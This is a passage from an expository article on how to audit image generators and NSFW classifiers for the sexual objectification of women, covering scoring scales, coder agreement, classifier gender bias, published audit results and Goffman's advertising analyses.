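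But the ratio treats all body skin alike. If a lower neckline exposes another 2,000 pixels of the woman's breasts, her score rises from 0.20 to 0.22, just as it would if rolled-up sleeves exposed another 2,000 pixels of her arms. A wet T-shirt counts as clothing. Hair also affects the score. Someone in the same clothes with 2,000 pixels of hair instead of 8,000 would score 18,000/84,000 = 0.21. Long hair therefore gives women slightly lower scores than short-haired men who show the same amount of skin.

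Segmentation programs make mistakes, for example by labelling beige trousers as skin. Auditors should check a sample of the labelled pictures by eye, including pictures of men and women with a range of skin tones, because errors that are more common for one group would look like a difference in how much skin the pictures show.

Another approach is to record what people are wearing. Zhang and colleagues listed 15 items, including boots, skirts, suits and ties, and had people mark which ones appeared in each picture. For each item, they subtracted its frequency in pictures of men from its frequency in pictures of women. The average of these differences, ignoring plus and minus signs, is the generator's score. Suppose the list had only three items, and dresses appeared in 30% of women's pictures and 0% of men's, suits in 5% and 25%, and shirts in 40% and 50%. The score would be (0.30 + 0.20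 + 0.10)/3 = 0.20. The researchers call this a "difference" rather than a "bias" because they do not assume that men and women should wear the same things.

Zhang and colleagues' list measures how strongly a generator separates men's clothes from women's, but it doesn't distinguish a ball gown from a minidress. An objectification audit could keep the method and use items such as "bare midriff", "low neckline", "skin-tight" and "underwear". They also tried to automate the marking. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, did poorly when they used it to score how closely each picture matched a phrase such as "a dress". Classifiers they trained for each item matched the human annotators' labels much better.

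### Pose, camera angle and the sexualization scale

Pose and camera angle are harder to score because their meaning depends on the rest of the picture. A camera near the ground can make a politician look imposing, or it can point up a woman's skirt. An auditor can record whether the camera is above, level with or below the figure's eyes, but can interpret the angle only by also considering which part of the body the picture emphasizes.

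One way to combine features is to add them up. Hatton and Trautner (2011), in *Equal Opportunity Objectification*, did this for the covers of the music magazine *Rolling Stone*. They scored 1,006 images of men and women on 11 features:

| Feature | Points | What earns the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0–5 | Wearing nothing, or almost nothing |
| Touch | 0–3 | Explicitly sexual touching |
| Pose | 0–2 | Lying down or, for women, sitting with legs spread wide |
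| Mouth | 0–2 | Wide open but passive, tongue showing, or something in the mouth |
| Breasts or chest | 0–2 | A major focus of the picture |
| Genitals | 0–2 | A major focus of the picture |
| Buttocks | 0–2 | A major focus of the picture |
| Text | 0–2 | An explicit reference to sex in the words about the person |
| Framing | 0–1 | More than the head and shoulders visible |
| Sex act | 0–1 | A real or simulated sex act |
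| Sexual role play | 0–1 | Symbols such as childlike clothes or a dog collar |

The maximum score is 23 points. Based on how the scores clustered, Hatton and Trautner classed images with 0 to 4 points as nonsexualized, 5 to 9 as sexualized and 10 or more as "hypersexualized". In their summary for The Society Pages (2011), a sociology website, they reported that 176 images scored 0 and that the highest score was 20.

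Hatton and Trautner illustrate the scale's advantage over a measure of nudity by comparing two covers on which everyone is naked and kneeling. The members of the band Blind Melon slump and look sombrely at the camera with their mouths closed, and their cover scores 9. The model Laetitia Casta arches her back on a bed of rose petals, with her lips parted and an arm over her head, and her cover scores 15.

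The scale needs some changes before auditors can use it on generated pictures. Most of these pictures have no accompanying text, which reduces the maximum score to 21 and makes the old cut-offs harder to reach. A cover with two stars of the television show *Gossip Girl* scored 12, including 2 points for the words "nasty thrill". Without those points, it would have scored 10, just enough to count as hypersexualized.

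Another problem is that ordinary behaviour earns points. A generated picture might show a woman waiting for a bus. She sits on a bench (1 point) with her hands clasped (1) and her lips slightly apart (1), she wears a sleeveless top (1), and the picture shows her whole body (1). With a total of 5, she counts as "sexualized". That is a poor description of someone at a bus stop, though it may be reasonable for a magazine cover, where a photographer has arranged every detail. The rule for pose also treats the sexes differently, since only women get 2 points for sitting with their legs wide apart. An auditor who wants to compare women with men has to apply the same rule to both.

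The weights are also debatable, since nudity can add 5 points while a sex act adds only 1. It is therefore best to report each feature as well as the total, so readers can see whether a difference between men and women comes from parted lips or from bare breasts.

### Human coding

People have to judge features such as pose and focus. Usually at least two coders score some of the same pictures independently, following a written codebook with examples. The examples should include both men and women, so that coders don't apply a stricter standard to one sex. Cheek's coders did not know the purpose of the study. Coders in an objectification audit may guess its purpose, but the auditor can hide the prompts and mix pictures of men and women in random order.

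The auditor then has to check whether the coders agree. The simple percentage of agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 pictures as sexualized, but only 5 of them are the same pictures. The coders agree on those 5 and on 85 others that neither marked, which is 90% agreement, even though they disagree about half of the pictures that each one marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

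κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90. The chance agreement pₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, because each coder labels 10% of the pictures "sexualized". Kappa is therefore 0.08/0.18 = 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

For lengths and ratios, auditors can use Krippendorff's alpha, which follows the same idea and works with any number of coders. Čuš Babič and colleagues obtained an alpha of 0.99 for the face-ism index. Cheek reported correlations of 0.98 and 0.97 between pairs of coders, but correlation is a weaker check because it would still be perfect if one coder's scores were all exactly 0.05 higher than the other's.

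Hatton and Trautner's kappa for their three categories was 0.972, which is almost perfect agreement. But scores of 5 and 9 fall into the same category, so the coders could have disagreed about individual features without lowering the kappa. The coders were the two researchers, who had written the rules and coded three years of covers together. Their agreement shows that people can learn to apply the scale consistently, but other people might not find the same pictures sexualized.

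Coders' backgrounds matter most when they give an overall impression of a picture. Abeba Birhane, an expert on image datasets, told the Guardian that there is no "single uncontested definition of raciness" and that the idea differs between cultures. An auditor should therefore say who the coders were and, if groups of them disagree, report each group's ratings separately. An average could hide that women found a set of pictures degrading and men did not.

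The wording of the task can also influence what coders notice. In *My Eyes Are Up Here*, Gervais, Holland and Dodd (2013) tracked the eyes of 65 students as they looked at photographs of women in white tank tops and jeans. Students asked to judge the women's appearance looked longer at chests and waists, and less at faces, than those asked to judge personality. A coder rating how sexual a woman looks may similarly focus more on her body. Asking first about neutral features, such as what she is doing, might reduce this effect.

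### NSFW classifiers and their gender bias

Human coding is slow, so many auditors use NSFW classifiers instead. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, for example, used one from 2018. The accuracy of these classifiers varies widely. *DiffusionDB* (2022), which introduced the collection of user prompts, compared an image classifier's results with hand labels for 5,000 generated pictures. Only 31.5% of the pictures the classifier flagged were NSFW. It found only about 30% of the NSFW pictures, after an adjustment for how the researchers chose the sample.

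Newer classifiers are better. Abdel Magid and colleagues used one that was trained on 100,000 pictures and outperformed other public classifiers, especially on generated images. It sorts pictures into neutral, low, medium and high, and they counted everything except neutral as NSFW. An auditor who counted only "high" would get a much lower rate from the same pictures, so rates from different audits are comparable only if the audits use the same classifier and threshold.

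A more serious problem for an objectification audit is that a classifier may treat men and women differently. In The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists tested commercial tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon on hundreds of photographs. Microsoft's tool gave a picture of two women in underwear a 96% score for raciness, compared with 14% for two men in underwear. One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, then tested the tool on himself and scored below 22% when bare-chested in long trousers. His score was 97% when he put on a bra, which covered more of his chest, and 99% when he held the bra beside him.

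The journalists chose these examples and did not report error rates for a random sample. Microsoft replied that its initial investigation did not suggest disproportionately more false positives for women.

In a more systematic test, *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three classifiers on more than 22,000 photographs of people from two collections. They treated all the photographs as safe for work, so every flag counted as a false positive. All three classifiers flagged women more often than men, by as much as 17.9 percentage points. Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing for a camera. The classifiers flagged few men, many of whom looked feminine or did not conform to gender norms. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the classifiers highlighted women's faces, which suggests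 that the classifiers had partly learned to associate women themselves with sexual content.

One of the three classifiers was the type of filter built into Stable Diffusion 1.5. It compares each picture with 17 concepts that its makers have not disclosed. Leu and colleagues could not measure how many explicit pictures the classifiers missed, because they had no suitably labelled collection of pictures.

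The direction of the bias varies between programs. Zawadzka and Głomb (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, used photographs from one of the same collections to compare such classifiers with newer vision-language models, which can explain their decisions in words. Two models were stricter with pictures of men, while two others removed more pictures of women. Being able to give reasons did not consistently reduce the bias. An auditor therefore has to measure a classifier's errors for each sex rather than assume that it exaggerates the sexualization of women.

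### Correcting for unequal errors

Unequal errors can create a gender gap where none exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a generator's pictures are sexualized for both women and men. The classifier catches 90% of the sexualized pictures of either sex, which is its sensitivity. It also wrongly flags 12% of the harmless pictures of women and 4% of those of men. With 1,000 pictures of each, the results are:

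| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualized pictures correctly flagged | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Harmless pictures wrongly flagged | 108 of 900 | 36 of 900 |
| Total flagged | 198 | 126 |
| Reported rate | 19.8% | 12.6% |

The audit would report a gap of 7.2 percentage points, all of it due to the classifier. If the auditor knows the error rates, a simple formula can recover the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

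For women, this gives (0.198 − 0.12)/(0.90 − 0.12) = 0.078/0.78 = 10%. For men, it gives (0.126 − 0.04)/(0.90 − 0.04) = 0.086/0.86 = 10%.

To estimate the error rates, the auditor needs people to label a random sample of the audit's own pictures. The rates that Leu and colleagues measured come from ordinary photographs and may not apply to generated pictures or to a different classifier. Sensitivity could also differ between men and women, so the sample has to contain enough sexualized pictures of each.

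The correction makes the results less precise. If the 12% false-positive rate comes from 200 harmless pictures of women, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 7.5% to 16.5%. Using those two values in the formula, the corrected rate for women could be from about 4.5% to 15%, even if the sensitivity is exactly 90%. In an audit of a few hundred pictures, it may be simpler to have people code all of them. A classifier is more useful when there are tens of thousands.

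### Whether the indicators measure objectification or modesty

Even an accurate measure of bare skin can be misleading about objectification. Hatton and Trautner's scale would give a picture of a swimmer in mid-stroke 4 points for her swimsuit and 1 for the full-body view, which is already enough to class her as "sexualized". A picture of a headless woman in a buttoned suit, with her chest in the centre of the frame, would get 1 point for the emphasis on her chest and 1 for showing more than a head, so she would be "nonsexualized". The skin-exposure ratio would also rank the swimmer higher, even though the picture of the suit leaves out everything about the woman except her body.

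*The Sexual OBjectification and EMotion database* (Ruzzante, Monachesi and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies in which people perceived women in bikinis or underwear as less human than fully dressed women. Other studies it cites found that posture and revealing clothes separately affected how much people objectified a woman. If these findings hold, counting such features is a reasonable, though indirect, way to find pictures that encourage viewers to see a woman as an object.

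Some researchers had objected to calling pictures that combine several sexual features objectifying, because the women often look active, confident and full of desire. Hatton and Trautner replied that when nudity, pose, touch and text all point to sex, viewers are unlikely to see anything else. Their argument supports treating a high score on their scale as a sign of objectification more strongly than it supports treating any single indicator that way.

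One objection is that the indicators mostly measure modesty. When Guardian journalists tested a US National Cancer Institute photograph demonstrating a breast examination, Microsoft's tool rated it "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) found that three classifiers could not reliably distinguish artistic from pornographic nudity from visual information alone, even after further training. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told the Guardian that such ratings spread the idea that "women must cover themselves up more than men". An audit could have the same effect. If a developer adjusted a generator only to lower its skin-exposure score, the easiest solution would be to put more clothes on women, including swimmers and breastfeeding mothers, and leave the poses and crops unchanged.

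Ruzzante and colleagues photographed ten models in a black jumper and in a black bra, with the same neutral posture, and called the bra condition "objectified". That is a sensible way to make comparable pictures for experiments, but an auditor who applied the same label to generated pictures would be assuming the link between clothing and objectification instead of testing it.

A picture alone also doesn't determine whether a viewer objectifies the woman in it. The women in the experiment by Gervais and colleagues were fully clothed, and students looking at the same photographs paid more attention to chests and waists when they were judging appearance. The same feature can have different meanings in pictures of men and women. Hatton and Trautner describe the philosopher Susan Bordo's comparison of advertisements in which people have their trousers around their ankles. To Bordo, the women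 looked exposed, like victims in a film, while the men looked confident and slightly challenging. A coder using the scale could give both the same score.

The modesty objection is strongest against judgments about single pictures and raw totals. It is weaker when an auditor compares matched prompts for women and men in a context that gives no reason for bare skin. If a generator puts women but not men in low-cut tops at a desk, the result shows that it treats women's bodies as something to display, even if low-cut tops are unobjectionable in themselves. The face-ism index largely avoids the objection because it does not depend on clothing, but its results can also be ambiguous. Čuš Babič and colleagues found that women's faces were less prominent than men's even in selfies. Objectification theory could attribute this to self-objectification, but some of the women may have wanted to show their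 clothes.

Auditors can test whether an indicator measures objectification or only bare skin. They could collect pictures of swimmers racing, swimwear models posing, clothed women working and clothed women whose heads are outside the frame, so that bare skin and presentation vary independently. Coders would then answer a question closer to the theory, such as whether the person's main function is to be looked at, which the researcher Katharina Lindner used for magazine advertisements in 2004. If an indicator rises with bare skin but not with the coders' answers, the auditor should report it as a measure of exposure, not objectification.

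## What audits of single-figure pictures have found

Early audits of objectification tested CLIP and the first versions of Stable Diffusion, and later ones added DALL·E 3, Midjourney and other generators. The later audits consistently found that generators mostly draw young, thin people. Findings vary more on whether generators sexualize women more than men, because each audit used different models, prompts and measures.

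### What CLIP associates with women's bodies

Psychologists have found that people attribute fewer emotions, thoughts and intentions to someone they see as an object. *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether nine CLIP models make a similar association. Eight came from OpenAI, and the ninth was OpenCLIP, an open version trained on LAION pictures.

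The test used Ruzzante and colleagues' photographs of ten women, each shown with angry, sad and happy expressions in both a black top and a black bra. Wolfe and colleagues could therefore compare pictures of the same woman with the same expression in different clothes.

CLIP can measure how similar a photograph is to a phrase. For each emotion, the researchers wrote 30 phrases that mentioned it, such as "angry woman", and 30 that were identical except for the missing emotion, such as "woman". Each photograph then gets a score:

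s = average similarity to the emotion phrases − average similarity to the plain phrases

The embedding association test compares the scores of the two sets of photographs:

d = (average s when fully clothed − average s when partly clothed) / (standard deviation of s across all the photographs)

If the clothed photographs average 0.030, the partly clothed ones 0.018, and the standard deviation is 0.012, then d = (0.030 − 0.018)/0.012 = 1.0, so CLIP associates the emotion more strongly with the clothed women. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With two sets of equal size, d cannot exceed 2.

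For clearly visible anger, the effect was statistically significant in seven of the nine models, and for clearly visible sadness in five. Results for four of the models show how much they varied (asterisks mark significant effects):

| CLIP model | Anger | Sadness | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.37* | 1.61* | 1.26* |
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 1.09* | 0.95* | 0.22 |
| OpenAI RN50x4 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
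| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 0.26 | 0.33 | −1.08* |

The last row matters most for image generation because Stable Diffusion 1.4 used the text encoder from ViT-L/14. ViT-L/14 showed no significant effect for anger or sadness, and it associated happiness more strongly with the partly clothed women. The test also depends on CLIP's image encoder, which Stable Diffusion does not use to interpret a prompt, so the results are good evidence about several CLIP models but weak evidence about what Stable Diffusion draws.

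Wolfe and colleagues point out that no similar set of photographs of men exists, and that all ten women are white. Without photographs of men, they could not tell whether CLIP treats images of women differently or gives less weight to the face whenever someone is unusually undressed. Maps of the regions that most influenced one model's output covered only the face when the women wore tops, but both face and chest when they wore bras. A photograph of a shirtless man might produce the same change.

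The association did carry over to Antarctic Captions, a program that writes captions by using CLIP to choose words that fit a picture. Wolfe and colleagues had it write 1,000 captions for each photograph. Words for the woman's emotion appeared about half as often when she wore a bra. When the women in bras looked angry, fewer than one caption in 1,000 mentioned anger. One caption added a male audience: "A woman that models for men in a bra on a floor."

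In another experiment, Wolfe and colleagues collected photographs of female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives, 20 of each, excluding any sexually suggestive ones. They compared how closely the photographs matched sexual phrases, such as "person to undress", and professional ones, such as "surgeon". Relative to the men, women were closer to the sexual phrases in eight of the nine models for chief executives, seven for doctors and three for scientists. ViT-L/14 showed the effect for doctors (1.11) and chief executives (0.68) but not for scientists.

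These scores are also differences, so a score can rise because the similarity to the sexual phrases is higher or because the similarity subtracted from it is lower. Suppose photographs of female and male doctors have the same similarity to the sexual phrases, 0.18, but the women's similarity to the medical phrases is 0.24 and the men's is 0.27. The women score 0.18 − 0.24 = −0.06 and the men score 0.18 − 0.27 = −0.09. The result would be read as CLIP associating the women more with sex, although the whole difference comes from the stereotype that doctors are men. Reporting the two similarities separately would show which one caused the difference.

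Wolfe and colleagues also prompted two generators, VQGAN-CLIP and Stable Diffusion 1.4, with only a teenager's age and sex. An NSFW classifier flagged the pictures of girls far more often than those of boys. Both generators are now mainly of historical interest, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 still uses CLIP's ViT-L/14 text encoder alongside two others.

### Differences between nationalities

Ghosh and Caliskan wanted to know whom Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model from late 2022, draws when asked for "a person". They made 50 pictures from each of 136 prompts, all beginning "a front-facing photo of". They had not planned to study sexualization, and the first sign of it was the black squares that the filter returned in place of some pictures of women. The paper gives an average of 7 to 10 in every 50 for the affected nationalities, although its count for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru together is only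 17 in 150, or about 6 in 50.

They then ran the pictures through the NSFW classifier that Wolfe and colleagues had used. It estimates the probability that a picture belongs to each of five categories, including "sexy", which means sexually explicit but not pornographic, and "neutral". Ghosh and Caliskan counted pictures as NSFW if the "sexy" score was higher than the "neutral" one. They published these averages:

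| Women from | "Sexy" | "Neutral" |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| USA | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Australia | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| UK | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 |

The four Latin American countries stand out as the only ones that meet the paper's own definition of NSFW. The paper also describes Indian and Egyptian women as highly sexualized, but the scores hardly support this. Indian women scored only slightly higher than American women, and Egyptian women scored lower. The claim rests mostly on the researchers' observation that the pictures emphasized breasts and hips. The scores also don't show a general pattern for women of colour, since Ethiopian and Japanese women scored slightly lower than British women.

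The British score is uncertain because the paper gives it as 0.16 in the table, the introduction and a caption, but as 0.11 in the discussion of the results. The paper's statement that European women had the lowest scores is consistent with 0.11 but not with 0.16.

A more serious problem is that the two scores add up to more than 1 in nine of the eleven rows, including totals of 1.24 for Colombia and 1.20 for Mexico. If a classifier divides its probability among five categories, the scores for any two of them cannot total more than 1, and neither can their averages over the same pictures. Rounding could explain the American total of 1.01 but not the larger ones. The ranking may still be right, but the scores can't be trusted as precise probabilities until someone recalculates them from the pictures, which are public.

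Some of the difference in scores may also come from cropping, because most of the pictures of American and European women were headshots, in which a classifier has little to flag. Cropping would still be relevant to objectification, but it would require a different remedy from revealing clothes. Each nationality also had only one prompt for women, so the results may not hold for other prompts, such as "a woman from Peru cooking dinner".

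Auditors are unlikely to find such differences unless they name a nationality or ethnicity, because the default pictures show so few people of colour. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar and colleagues had people rate skin type in pictures from two newer models, and 86.5% of the ratings fell into the three lightest of six types. Weinmann and colleagues noticed that people of colour were missing from almost all their conditions.

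*Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) found racial differences in how two of four image generators dressed girls. It found no such differences in the other two, Stable Diffusion and FLUX. This is compatible with the result from Stable Diffusion 2.1, because the study compared racial groups rather than nationalities and looked at a different age group.

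### Differences between women and men

In Ghosh and Caliskan's audit, pictures of women had an average "sexy" score of 0.26, compared with 0.10 for people of nonbinary gender and 0.04 for men. Ghosh and Caliskan considered the classifier cautious because of a check by Wolfe and colleagues on 200 pictures of young adults. Two human raters judged 75% and 88% of the women's pictures sexualized, while the classifier flagged only 47%. The raters judged 9% and 12% of the men's pictures sexualized, and the classifier flagged 3%. The classifier therefore understated the gap between women and men. But those pictures came from VQGAN-CLIP, which often produced distorted, cartoonish figures, so the classifier may make different errors on pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

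Weinmann and colleagues measured how women and men were presented, but not how sexualized they were. This part of their audit used 768 of their 1,344 portraits, half of men and half of women. The face filled an average of 13% of the picture for men and 10% for women, a medium-sized difference (d = 0.66). This measure differs slightly from the face-ism index because it compares the face with the whole picture, so a wide background lowers the score. When the researchers measured 30 of the pictures both ways, the two scores had a correlation of 0.87.

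They also measured the sideways tilt of the head, which averaged 7.7 degrees for women and 5.6 for men. Women smiled more broadly than men on both platforms that drew smiling people. Earlier research links tilted heads and smiles with low dominance. Drawing women with more tilted heads and broader smiles is gender stereotyping, but it does not necessarily present them as bodies for others to use.

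The three platforms did not share one pattern:

| Platform | Smaller faces for women | More head tilt for women |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Yes | Yes, a clear difference |
| Midjourney 6.1 | Yes | No |
| Stable Diffusion XL | No | Yes, a small difference |

Midjourney would have looked unbiased in an audit that measured only head tilt, as would Stable Diffusion XL in one that measured only face size, so a single indicator is a poor basis for ranking generators. Because there was only one prompt for each sex, the results are also weak evidence of how the generators depict women in other situations.

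Dinkar and colleagues asked 60 women aged 20 to 35 and living in the UK to rate how sexualized 1,200 pictures looked, on a scale from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work). Each picture received three ratings. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a 2024 model, and F-Lite, a 2025 model whose developers trained it only on pictures marked as safe for work. Of all the ratings, 22% were in the upper half of the scale, which the paper reports as 22% of pictures containing explicit content. Some of those pictures showed nudity, but a rating of 4 could also mean that a participant found the clothes rather suggestive.

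The researchers asked GPT-4, a language model, for positive, negative and neutral adjectives and used them in prompts such as "a woman with a straight nose", which counted as positive. They reported that neutral prompts for women produced less sexualized pictures than several other conditions did. For example, the average sexualization rating was 0.47 points lower for neutral prompts for women than for negative ones.

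The direction of that difference is uncertain. The researchers interpreted the difference in the table as the first condition's average minus the second's, but the statsmodels function they used normally subtracts the first from the second. If they left its output unchanged, neutral prompts for women produced the more sexualized pictures. The raw ratings would show which condition scored higher.

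One of their results does not depend on the order of subtraction. Ratings of pictures from neutral prompts for women and for men differed by only 0.045 points, which is no detectable difference. This comparison is the closest to a test with matched prompts, and it conflicts with the large gap that Ghosh and Caliskan found. For positive prompts, the ratings for women and men differed by 0.43 points, but which sex was rated higher depends on the unresolved order of subtraction.

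The conflict between the two audits has at least three possible explanations:

- **The models.** Stable Diffusion 3.5 is two years newer than version 2.1, with different training data and text encoders, and Ghosh and Caliskan did not test F-Lite at all. It may simply sexualize women less.
- **The prompts.** Ghosh and Caliskan asked for a front-facing photo and often named a country. Dinkar and colleagues asked for a "full length realistic photo", which shows the body and clothes of both sexes. Their neutral prompts were also not neutral in the usual sense, because the list of neutral words included "curvy" and "full-figured". The positive words included "alluring" and "voluptuous".
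- **The measures.** A classifier that has partly learned to associate women with sexual content would exaggerate the gap. Human raters may reduce it if they expect women to show more skin and judge men by a stricter standard. Dinkar and colleagues also showed participants the prompt above each picture, which may have influenced their ratings.

The published results are not enough to separate these explanations, because the model, the prompts and the measure all changed at once. An auditor could separate them by running both sets of prompts on both Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 and scoring every picture with the classifier and with human raters who cannot see the prompts. If the gap disappeared only in the newer model, whichever prompts and measure the auditor used, the model would be the best explanation.

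Comparisons within a single audit are more informative than comparisons between audits. Weinmann and colleagues sent the same prompts to three platforms in the same weeks, so differences in the results must come from the platforms. Dinkar and colleagues found no significant difference between Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite, even though only F-Lite's developers had restricted its training to pictures labelled safe. This is some evidence that training on such pictures does not guarantee less sexualized output, although the labels may have been unreliable.

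These results don't cover the newest generators. Audits by Balestri and by Dai and colleagues tested more recent systems, including GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana 2, but for other stereotypes. The platforms in Weinmann and colleagues' audit differed too much to assume that a new one behaves like an old one, so an auditor would have to measure directly whether those newer systems sexualize women.

### Sexualization and idealization

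The most consistent finding is about how the people look rather than how the pictures present them. *How AI's distorted body ideals could contribute to body dysmorphia* (Thibodeau, Sabiston and Gollish, 2026) describes an analysis of 300 pictures from DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. All the women looked young, 87.5% were thin and 87.5% wore revealing clothes. Of the men, 93.3% looked young, 68.4% were lean and 54.2% were muscular. None of the pictures showed a larger body, wrinkles, baldness or a visible disability.

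The same pattern appeared when the prompts did not mention sport. University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes* reports on 120 pictures that Thibodeau's team made by asking for a full-body portrait photo of "a female" or "a male". None of the women looked older than 40. More than 90% of the pictures showed shiny hair, clear skin and symmetrical faces.

Other audits found similar patterns. Of the ratings Dinkar and colleagues collected, 74% placed the person between 18 and 34. Weinmann and colleagues saw no overweight or visibly disabled people, though Midjourney's pictures showed some variety of body types. Some idealized features appeared even when the prompt asked for something else. Dinkar and colleagues requested "a woman with narrow lips" and got women with fuller ones, and some of the pictures of "a man with deep wrinkles" showed no obvious wrinkles. These are individual examples,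 however, and overall, participants did not find that pictures matched negative descriptions less well than positive ones.

This tendency to make people young, thin and flawless is idealization, and it can occur without sexualization. For example, a generator might draw every female surgeon as a 25-year-old with perfect skin, in loose scrubs, concentrating on an operation. Sexualization can also occur without idealization, as in a picture of a heavy, middle-aged woman that crops out her head and centres on her cleavage.

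Dinkar and colleagues' ratings give some support to treating attractiveness and sexualization as separate. Pictures from flattering and unflattering descriptions did not differ significantly in how sexualized they looked, whether they showed women, men or non-binary people. If sexualization were simply a result of making people attractive, the flattering descriptions should have produced more sexualized pictures.

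Objectification theory applies most directly to sexualization, a visible sign of treating a person as a body for others to use. Idealization enters the theory later, through the cultural ideal that leads to body shame. Pictures of flawless women can help set that ideal even when they are not sexualized. But the theory does not imply that every picture of a beautiful woman objectifies her.

An account of beauty standards is a better fit for idealization alone. Dinkar and colleagues take theirs from Naomi Wolf's book *The Beauty Myth* (1991), which argues that such standards harm women whether or not they meet them. Thibodeau and colleagues use objectification theory and theories of social media. This suits their study, which measured both idealization and sexualization, but it makes their results easy to misread. Their finding that all the women looked young is evidence of idealization, while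 their finding that 87.5% wore revealing clothes is possible evidence of sexualization.

The evidence on clothing is also harder to interpret than it looks. All the athletes in the Toronto pictures, including the men, wore revealing exercise gear, which is normal for runners and swimmers. The paper's summary gives no figure for men's clothing overall, so it does not show how much the sexes differed.

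*The 'Ideal' Body According to AI*, a smaller analysis of 48 pictures, did make that comparison and found that women wore significantly more revealing clothes than men. Its coders also recorded objectification separately from body fat and muscularity, and judged female athletes more objectified than male athletes. Only half of the pictures showed athletes, so this result is based on about a dozen pictures of each sex.

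Idealization and sexualization also affect men differently. Most of the men in the Toronto pictures were young and lean, and the large majority of athletes of both sexes were muscular. An audit that combined the two in one score might therefore find little difference between women and men, even if the generator put only the women in low-cut tops.

Separate scores would also prevent a developer from fixing one problem and claiming to have fixed both. If a developer added pictures of older and heavier women to the training data, the generator might draw a more realistic range of people but still dress the women in tighter clothes than the men. If the developer instead trained the generator to draw modest clothes, every woman in an office might wear a buttoned suit but still look like a 22-year-old fashion model.

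## Measuring pictures of men and women together

Most of the audits described so far used prompts for one person at a time, so they could not have found a man staring at a woman's body. Objectification theory places such pictures in its second arena, media that depict encounters. Auditors of image generators have largely neglected this arena, but researchers have studied it in advertisements since the 1970s, and auditors can adapt their methods.

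### What the theory took from advertising

For the second arena, Fredrickson and Roberts relied on earlier analyses of advertisements, in which men looked directly at their female partners far more often than women looked directly at their male partners. One of their sources was the sociologist Erving Goffman, whose *Gender Commercials* (1976) sorted hundreds of advertisements and news photographs into themes. Later researchers mostly cite the book version, *Gender Advertisements* (1979).

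In "anchored drift", one of Goffman's themes, a woman in close physical contact with a man gazes into the middle distance or fiddles with his clothing, as though his alertness were enough for both of them. The man may look wary, but Goffman describes him as monitoring their surroundings, not inspecting her body. The theme is therefore better evidence that women did not look back than that men stared at them.

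Goffman's theme of averted eyes comes closer to a one-way gaze. He illustrates it with a scene by James Joyce in which a girl standing in a stream notices a young man's worshipping gaze, meets it for a while and then looks down at the water.

Goffman chose his pictures "at will" and did not try to show how common the patterns he described were. He warned that the larger the collection, the easier it is to find examples of any theme. This warning is even more relevant to image generators, which can produce thousands of pictures in a day. An auditor who publishes six pictures of men leering at women has shown only that the generator can produce such pictures, not how often it does.

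He also suggested imagining each picture with the sexes switched, as a way to notice stereotypes that otherwise look natural. An auditor can ask the image generator for the switched picture instead of imagining it.

### Goffman's categories and a later replication

Goffman grouped his themes into six categories. Mager and Helgeson (2010), in *Fifty Years of Advertising Images*, looked for them in 3,212 advertisements from seven American magazines, published between 1950 and 2000. They describe their study as applying all of his categories, but their coding scheme covers only four:

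| Category | What Goffman described | Mager and Helgeson's result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative size | Men taller than women, except for some men of lower social class | Not coded |
| Feminine touch | Women stroking or barely touching objects, or touching themselves | More common for women |
| Function ranking | Men leading or instructing when a man and a woman work together | Men led more often |
| The family | Fathers standing slightly apart from everyone else | Not coded |
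| Ritualization of subordination | Women placed lower than men, lying on beds or floors, bending a knee, tilting their heads | More common for women, and increasing |
| Licensed withdrawal | Women covering their faces, looking away, daydreaming or peeping from behind something | More common for women, with no trend |

Subordination in advertisements increased substantially, mostly among women. Between 1950 and 1960, about 21 women and 9 men were shown as subordinate per 100 advertisements. Between 1985 and 2000, the figures were 32 women and 10 men.

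In the advertisements Mager and Helgeson studied for function ranking, the rate of men in leading roles fell from 2.6 to 0.9 per 100 advertisements, and the rate of women in leading roles fell from 1.3 to 0.3. Mager and Helgeson saw the decline for men as progress towards equality, but men's share of the leading roles rose from about two-thirds to three-quarters. The rates are too low to establish that men's share really increased, though they don't show that it fell.

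Most of the study's results also combine pictures of couples with pictures of people alone, so a woman lying alone on a bed adds as much to the subordination rate as a woman lying at a standing man's feet. The coders recorded daydreaming and covered faces, but the published summary of the coding scheme has no item for who looks at whom. The study therefore can't confirm the pattern that Fredrickson and Roberts took from advertising.

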